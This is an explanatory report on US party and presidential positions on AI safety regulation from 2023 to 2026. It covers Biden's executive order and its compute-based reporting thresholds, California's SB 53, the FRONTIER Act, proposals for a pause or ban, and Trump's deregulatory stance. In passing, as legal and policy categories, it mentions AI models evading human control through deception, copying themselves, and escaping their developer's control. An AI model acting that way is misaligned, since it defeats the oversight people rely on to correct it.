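# Party and Presidential Positions on AI Safety in the United States

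## What the parties disagree about and what government can do

AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, became a national political issue in the United States in 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. American politicians disagree about which harms they mean, how likely those harms are, and whether companies, states or the federal government should prevent them. Party membership only roughly predicts their views. In the Axios report *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) described a president committed to building faster and regulating less, and a Democratic Party that distrusts the AI companies but cannot agree on whether to stop them. In September 2026, Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont, spoke separately at an event in Washington and both called for limits on the technology,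 according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

### Catastrophic risk and societal harms

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "AI safety" to refer to two kinds of danger. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, comparable damage, or humans losing control of AI systems. For example, a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Societal harms, such as job loss, damage to children, surveillance, concentrated power, or bias that leads a facial-recognition system to put an innocent man in prison, can occur without a catastrophe.

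Vice President Kamala Harris addressed both catastrophic risks and existing harms from AI in a London speech in November 2023, the day before she took part in an international summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demand global action. She then asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is not "existential for him", and concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". In a note to reporters that day, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), a White House official described the same range, from "potentially catastrophic risks to societal harms that are already happening".

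Harris makes a strong case for not forgetting the people AI is already hurting. Her argument is less useful to an official deciding where to put staff and money, because the two kinds of danger require different work. Testing a model for knowledge of pathogens does not show whether a hospital's software discriminates, and a privacy law will not stop a cyberattack.

Lawmakers also need a definition that a court can apply. The text of California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online collection of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; for the purposes of the act, it is a model whose training took more than 10²⁶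 computing operations. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or similarly unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition requires a single incident, so it excludes gradual harm of any size, such as a model slowly putting a million people out of work. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

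A politician can fear one kind of AI danger and dismiss the other. In a 2023 op-ed for The Hill, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, dismissed robots taking over the world as the stuff of science fiction and sensational news. He expected misuse of personal data, misinformation, economic disruption and a Chinese-style surveillance state instead. The Press Herald reported that he ranked even antitrust problems above the idea of AI ending humanity. Yet in July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models. In a statement from his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, he promised that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

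His view of the danger had clearly changed, but his view of who should act had changed less. In 2023 he wanted Congress to set a single federal standard for personal data and warned against leaving AI to a new bureaucracy. The 2026 bill also sets a single national standard, but it creates a new official in the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules.

### From voluntary commitment to permanent ban

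Governments have seven main tools for dealing with AI risk. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are voluntary commitments, reporting requirements, testing before release, licensing, liability, a development pause and a permanent ban.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. The Biden administration obtained several in 2023, on matters such as reporting vulnerabilities and keeping models out of the hands of bad actors. Harris called them only "an initial step" because, she argued, some technology companies put profit first when nobody regulates them. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a later statement from Sanders' office, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay their work if the technology advanced faster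 than their safeguards. They charged that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

A **reporting duty** requires a company to disclose information but lets it decide whether to release a model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a public authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and they must follow it, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable.

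Policies on **testing before release** differ in who does the testing. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. According to Basu, a plan that Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on in September 2026 would also have companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The FRONTIER Act goes further for the largest firms, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months. Each would have to retain a federally licensed outside assessor and give it unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The assessor would judge whether the firm's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard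 is open to dispute because there is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk.

**Licensing** reverses the default by requiring a company to get the government's permission before it proceeds. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it in September 2023 for language models on the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and for "high risk" applications such as face recognition. Applicants would have to test for harm before deployment and disclose failures afterwards, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Some in Congress doubted that an agency could do this well. Fox News quoted one objection from spring 2023 that the risks were too "theoretical and poorly defined" to expect a bureaucracy to handle them better than legislators.

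The same two senators wanted **liability**, which lets people sue a company for the harm its AI does. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's analysis, describes a right for private citizens to sue over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. The senators would also have made clear that Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from suits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Liability needs no regulator, and its strength depends on what courts award. It suits societal harms better than catastrophic ones, because a company that had contributed to thousands of deaths probably could not pay the damages, and the suit would come too late to prevent the deaths.

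A **development pause** is a temporary halt to building more advanced AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter in support of a related measure, a moratorium on building the data centers that train and run AI. The pause that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set its rules. The FRONTIER Act has a much narrower provision that would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a particular model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 90 days without a new finding.

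Sanders and Casar would add a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence to also include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

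### What presidents, Congress and states can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can change how the government tests, buys and uses AI, but it binds companies only where a statute allows. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, a legal commentary on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, notes that an order alone creates no new statutory duties. Trump's order also did not cancel any state law. It works indirectly, through lawsuits, agency guidance and conditions on federal money, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. Orders are also easy to undo. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for Vermont legislators, notes that courts can review an order and that Trump had already revoked Biden's.

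Congress can create any of the compulsory instruments, but few bills pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a minority can block them by filibuster. According to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate even if every Democrat votes the same way. Budget measures and nominations need only a simple majority.

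The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) includes an Associated Press estimate that gives Democrats about 255 House seats. On those figures, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives. Ending the filibuster would make it easier to pass a bill in the Senate but would not change the votes needed to override a veto. For that reason, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) predicts that even sweeping reform will have little effect before 2029 if Trump uses his veto.

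States may pass their own AI laws unless federal law displaces them, which is called preemption. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress has clearly authorized. California passed its own law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk, though states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Because the bill would strengthen federal oversight but weaken state power, two lawmakers who are equally worried about catastrophe can disagree about it. Republicans have usually preferred to let states regulate, according to NPR, but House Republican leaders favor broad limits on state AI laws.

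### The mainstream of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the officials, laboratories and committee leaders in the mainstream of AI policy favored testing and reporting. Harris presented this position in London, where she announced the AI Safety Institute, a federal body to set standards for testing models. The leading laboratories had begun to publish their own safety frameworks. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans drew on nine "AI Insight Forums" to write a 31-page policy roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, May 2024). These people disagreed about a good deal, but most assumed that development would continue and that government should learn more about it. Blumenthal and Hawley, who proposed licenses, were near the edge of this mainstream.

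Supporters of the 2023 pause letter wanted further restrictions because they thought that knowing more was not enough while training continued. Others, on the permissive side, considered even mandatory reporting too much. Some were technology investors, and Basu still found such people among Trump's allies in 2026, when they dismissed the alarms as a ploy by the dominant companies to get favorable rules. Trump's return to office in January 2025 brought the permissive side into the White House.

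Being outside the mainstream does not make a view wrong, and what counts as mainstream has changed. By September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were themselves calling for slower AI development. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

### Two questions to put to each position

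Party and distance from the old mainstream do not determine what a politician wants, so it helps to ask which risk the politician takes seriously and who they think should act on it.

Sanders fears that humans will lose control of AI. He wants Congress to ban superintelligence and wants a new federal agency to enforce the ban. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, agrees that AI must be safe but fears that the United States will lose its lead to China. He says companies worried about the pace should slow themselves down.

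Johnson's fear of China is about the downsides of restraint itself, which are separate from the catastrophic risks and societal harms described above. Someone who takes both of those seriously can still judge that this fear outweighs them.

### Timeline

- **January 2021:** Joe Biden takes office with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Republicans control the House from January 2023.
- **October 2023:** Biden signs his executive order on AI.
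- **January 2025:** Trump takes office with Republican majorities in both chambers and revokes Biden's order.
- **July 2025:** The Senate almost unanimously rejects a ten-year state-law moratorium, a period in which states could not enforce their own AI laws, as McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) recounts.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents as a help to both safety and innovation.
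- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs his order against state AI laws and seeks a preempting federal law from Congress, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order on the national security risks of the most powerful models, in what IAPP's *A view from DC* calls a pivot toward oversight.
- **January 2027:** Democrats take control of both chambers after winning the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump remains president.

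## The Biden administration: safety rules by executive order

No federal statute governed the safety of frontier models when ChatGPT appeared, and Congress passed none while Joe Biden was president. His administration relied first on promises from companies and then on instructions to federal agencies. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. Fifteen companies had made such commitments by November, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

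Much of the testing was to be red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), lists misuse, societal risks and national security among the subjects of the testing. The companies also agreed to protect children and privacy, help people recognize AI-made media and keep their models from promoting discrimination. Biden's policy therefore already covered both catastrophic risk and societal harms before he signed any order on AI safety.

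Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Three months later, Biden made part of the commitments compulsory.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was aimed at the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and worked across many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were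 helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

Officials cannot apply that definition before a model is trained, because nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. Computation is easier to use because a developer can estimate it in advance. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report their location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under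 12 days.

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Two invented models show where the line falls:

- **Below the threshold:** A model with 70 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-sixteenth of the threshold, so its developer has nothing to report.
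- **Above the threshold:** A model with 1 trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer must report.

A much smaller model, with 10 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need only 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Its developer would have to report the model if the tokens were mainly biological sequences, but not if they were ordinary text.

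A developer above the line had to tell the government about three things:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to reduce the dangers they revealed.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, issued testing guidance, the third item covered tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. It covered only tests the company had run, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help make bioweapons had no result to report.

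Commerce began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

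The department thought that between zero and 15 companies were then above the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the true burden were several times the department's estimate, its cost would be small compared with that of training such a model.

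The reporting duty did not let the government stop a release, even if a company reported an alarming test result. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter, wanted a stronger rule. It asked the department to require fuller reports on red-teaming, a confidential channel for employees with concerns, and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*).

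### The AI Safety Institute and the national security memorandum

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the administration created the AI Safety Institute to do such work. Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The White House assigned it to produce guidelines, tools and benchmarks based on NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute was a technical office without a regulator's powers. To support it, NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would develop ways to evaluate AI systems.

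Biden's executive order required his advisers to draft a separate national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which he issued in October 2024. The order required the memorandum to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting more AI, and to set practices for managing risk where that AI might affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum also had to direct efforts to counter adversaries' use of AI.

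### Why a safety order became a partisan target

Safety and security came first among the order's eight principles. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order promised workers a say, "including through collective bargaining". It directed the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring for federal contractors, the Housing Department to address biased tenant screening, and the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing and predictive policing. It described this work as part of Biden's program to advance racial equity.

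Supporters considered this breadth a strength. In testimony at a March 2024 House Oversight Committee hearing, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, applauded the administration for putting words like "equity" and "parity" in the order. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, praised it for protecting privacy and civil rights while allowing innovation.

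The order's breadth also gave opponents more to attack, because a Republican could want the government to know about dangerous models and still dislike the federal equity programs in the same document. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, welcomed the parts on hiring AI specialists for the government. She was much more suspicious of the order's mention of disinformation and asked whether officials should decide what counts as disinformation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, feared that people would stop using AI to say things the government might dislike. Turner Lee answered that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability in high-stakes uses. The reporting duty gave the Commerce Department no power over a model's output, although the category "influence real or virtual events" was vague enough to raise the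 suspicion that it did.

Donald Trump had already promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In its platform of 8 July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) also pledged to repeal the order. It called the order "dangerous" and said it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The passage does not mention weapons, testing or the computation threshold, and it proposes no other way for the government to learn about dangerous models.

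Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Biden's method had provoked the party at least as much as the content of his order. He told the Washington Examiner, in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, that the pledge was an "unsurprising backlash" to a president who tried to make AI law by decree. Republicans did not object to executive orders on AI as such. Grant's *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* notes that Trump signed AI orders in his first term, including Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, which launched the American AI Initiative.

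The reaction to Biden's last AI order, in January 2025, suggests that the added social conditions lost him support. The order aimed to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, from the industry group NetChoice, called that aim a welcome change but condemned the order for its "politically-motivated mandates".

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

A narrower order would still have faced a legal objection. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps presidents ensure industry can supply the country's defense. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department relied on a section that lets the president require reports from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The department argued that makers of military equipment and security software already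 used AI and would need dual-use models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models, how reliable they were, whether an enemy could sabotage them and what an enemy could do with them.

Republicans began to object within weeks. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden used the act for AI but not to speed up permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said "there's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the department that the act lets the government promote production but not serve as a gatekeeper for new technology.

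Chilson gave the House Oversight Committee the fullest version of the argument. He said the act deals with threats to supply, but the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage to fix. Reports to the Commerce Department would not produce more AI. He also said the act could not be a shortcut around Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills.

Obernolte, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, challenged Raimondo on the same point in June 2024. He said the country was not at war and the companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," but said modern defense also depends on AI, chips, satellites and drones. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposes the duty, transcribed the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) and objected that she had identified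 no shortfall.

A shortage may not have been necessary, because the act's section on reports, as the department quoted it, covers studies of what industry can do and does not require one. The department was already using the same section to survey critical industries, though Thierer and Chilson told the hearing that they knew of no earlier case in which the government had used the act to extract information.

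The critics had a stronger case about the lack of limits. Mace said that the new powers had "no logical sunset", and Chilson saw no limiting principle. The department's reasoning would indeed cover almost any technology that the armed forces might buy. Enforcement was also unclear. William Timmons, another South Carolina Republican, pointed out that the act carries criminal penalties and asked who would go to jail. Turner Lee agreed that this needed clarification.

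Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, noted that none of the 28 bills had become law and said that a president must act on an urgent subject when Congress does not. Timmons replied that a slow Congress gives the president no right to legislate. Congress's inaction explains why Biden acted, but it did not broaden his authority under the statute.

Mace also worried about security. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and now her department would hold the secrets of the most powerful AI systems. Commerce promised confidentiality, and under the order companies would report how they guarded their weights without handing over the weights themselves. Still, a file showing where every large cluster was and how every leading model was defended would be valuable to a spy.

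Other complaints overstated what the order required. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the committee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". The order required developers to report test results but did not put government testers in charge.

### The complaint from the left

Other critics thought Washington was paying too much attention to the wrong danger. In March 2023, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter by arguing that talk of an all-powerful future AI distracts from how companies are already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

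Harris's London speech was one reply, since she insisted on covering present and future harms together. The order's sections on workers and civil rights were another. Those sections seem to have satisfied Pressley, who named facial recognition, deepfake pornography and biased algorithms as dangers at the hearing and defended the order as an answer to them.

The order required developers of the largest models to hand over information, but its sections on workers and civil rights mostly called for reports, guidance and best practices, and "encouraged" some regulators to consider using powers they already had. One reason for the difference is that discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, whereas no law made a developer disclose that its model could help build a weapon. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had also led to a binding final rule that applied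 nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI systems, and to guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits.

### What outlasted the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, note). The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically undo what agencies had done under them. Trump's next AI order directed officials to review all of those actions (Federal Register, 2025).

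The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The voluntary commitments had never depended on the order. The national security memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not by itself cancel it. The health rule had gone through formal rulemaking, so repealing it would take longer than revoking an order.

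The reporting requirement fared worst, because the permanent version was still only a proposal when Biden left office. In September 2025 it was still on a list of planned Commerce Department rules and therefore not binding, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The 10²⁶ threshold lasted longer because California wrote it that month into SB 53, a state law that no president can revoke.

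## The Trump administration's case against new AI rules

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Over the next six months, his administration set out its position that the United States must build AI faster than China and that new binding safety rules would get in the way. The administration acknowledged some of AI's dangers but objected to requiring developers by law to deal with them. Its main policy document of 2025 lists several of the catastrophic risks named in Biden's order, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security risks of the most powerful models.

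### From revocation to the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to suspend, revise or rescind any agency actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

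Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a successor to the summit Harris had attended in 2023. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect the company more than the public. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 other countries supported.

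In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Much of the institute's work continued. CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements with companies, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for security flaws and argue against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

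The action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 proposals to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and export American AI. The administration accepted that the most powerful systems might soon help people mount cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and it wanted CAISI to check for this. It also admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and called for research on the problem. The plan was stricter on biosecurity, proposing that research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. It contained no comparable duty for AI developers to test their models or report the results.

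Societal harms received less attention than they had under Biden. The plan proposed retraining for workers displaced by AI and help for courts dealing with deepfakes. But it directed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke those terms, the supplier may have to pay to shut the system down. Like any buyer, the government may specify what it wants, and the order states that it should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a company that sells one model to everybody has a reason to adjust it for its largest customers. Republicans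 had objected to Biden's order partly because it might let officials decide what counts as disinformation, and deciding whether a chatbot is neutral requires a similar judgment.

### The argument step by step

The administration has never presented its case as a formal argument, but its speeches and documents supply the steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage.
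2. Binding rules at home would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.
3. The gravest harms are speculative, and existing powers can deal with the rest.
4. The government should therefore impose no new binding rules.

The conclusion also holds only if the speed America would lose is worth more than the harm the rules would prevent. Someone can agree that leadership matters and that rules slow companies down, and still want a rule that delays a laboratory by one week and stops it from releasing a model that helps people make bioweapons. The case is therefore much stronger against a long development pause than against a requirement to report test results, although the administration rejected both in 2025.

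### Does the leader keep its advantage?

In the action plan, the administration compared AI to the space race and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. Trump made the same argument in Ireland on 13 September 2026, when he said, "Whoever wins AI wins," as Basu reported.

A lead in AI may not last. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. An AI lead could be even shorter, because competitors can hire away researchers, study published methods and train their own models on a rival's outputs. A country could also win the race and still lose control of the system it built, which is the outcome many advocates of slower development fear most.

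The administration can answer the first objection by pointing to the word "ecosystem". If foreign governments and companies build on American chips, cloud services and models, switching will be expensive even after a Chinese model catches up, so a lead in adoption can outlast a lead in quality. Some people calling for restraint also accept that the race matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

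Trump and Amodei disagree more about how to use a lead. In remarks quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera story, Trump said that advocates of "brakes" want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Amodei would give up some of that lead for safety. Whether America could do so and stay ahead depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Suppose that American laboratories are nine months ahead and China does not slow down. A three-month delay would leave America six months ahead, but a one-year delay would put it three months behind. Trump has not said how many months he thinks the lead is.

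### Do American rules slow only America?

Rules vary widely in how much they slow a company. The quarterly reports by email that Biden's Commerce Department proposed would have taken companies little time, whereas a licensing requirement could delay each release by months. Vance's warning that regulation could kill the industry is plausible for strict licensing but hard to apply to the proposed reports.

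The administration replies that rules accumulate. A company may face a modest federal duty, other duties in several states and more in Europe, and a large incumbent can afford the lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. The computation threshold in Biden's order and the revenue threshold for SB 53's stricter duties partly address this complaint because they spare small companies. They do not address the worry that a later official will lower a threshold or add to the list of questions.

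China also has binding AI rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules show that a country can regulate its AI companies and remain America's chief rival. They do not show that China would accept limits on its most capable models, because they serve censorship as well as safety and the Communist Party could relax them for a favored company.

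Washington can also protect its lead by slowing China directly. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

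Those sales are awkward for an administration that expects the winner of the race to win everything, because even a second-tier chip helps a rival train models. Officials have defended such exports as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China has placed few orders, which suggests that it sees the danger of dependence. The sales have therefore probably helped Chinese laboratories less than critics feared.

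### Trump's answer to the warnings of September 2026

Warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026 challenged the claim that the gravest harms are speculative. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei then called for AI models to be improved more slowly (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*).

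Trump first responded in Ireland, saying that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also spoke by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles, where he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and promised that "the robots will not be taking over". On 26 September he compared the warnings to those about global warming, saying, "You're all supposed to be dead now."

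This argument has some merit. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and no one can check it against a record of past AI takeovers. People who forecast disasters have often been wrong, and acting on every such forecast would take up most of a government's time. But an uncertain danger can justify a precaution if the harm is large enough and the precaution imposes little burden. Trump did not offer a lower probability or explain why the researchers were wrong about the technology.

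The word "hoax" also implies a motive. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. His allies answer that the rules would hurt competitors more. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. That theory could explain some of what a chief executive says, but it fits Coxon less well because he gave up his job. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motive does not show whether the danger is real.

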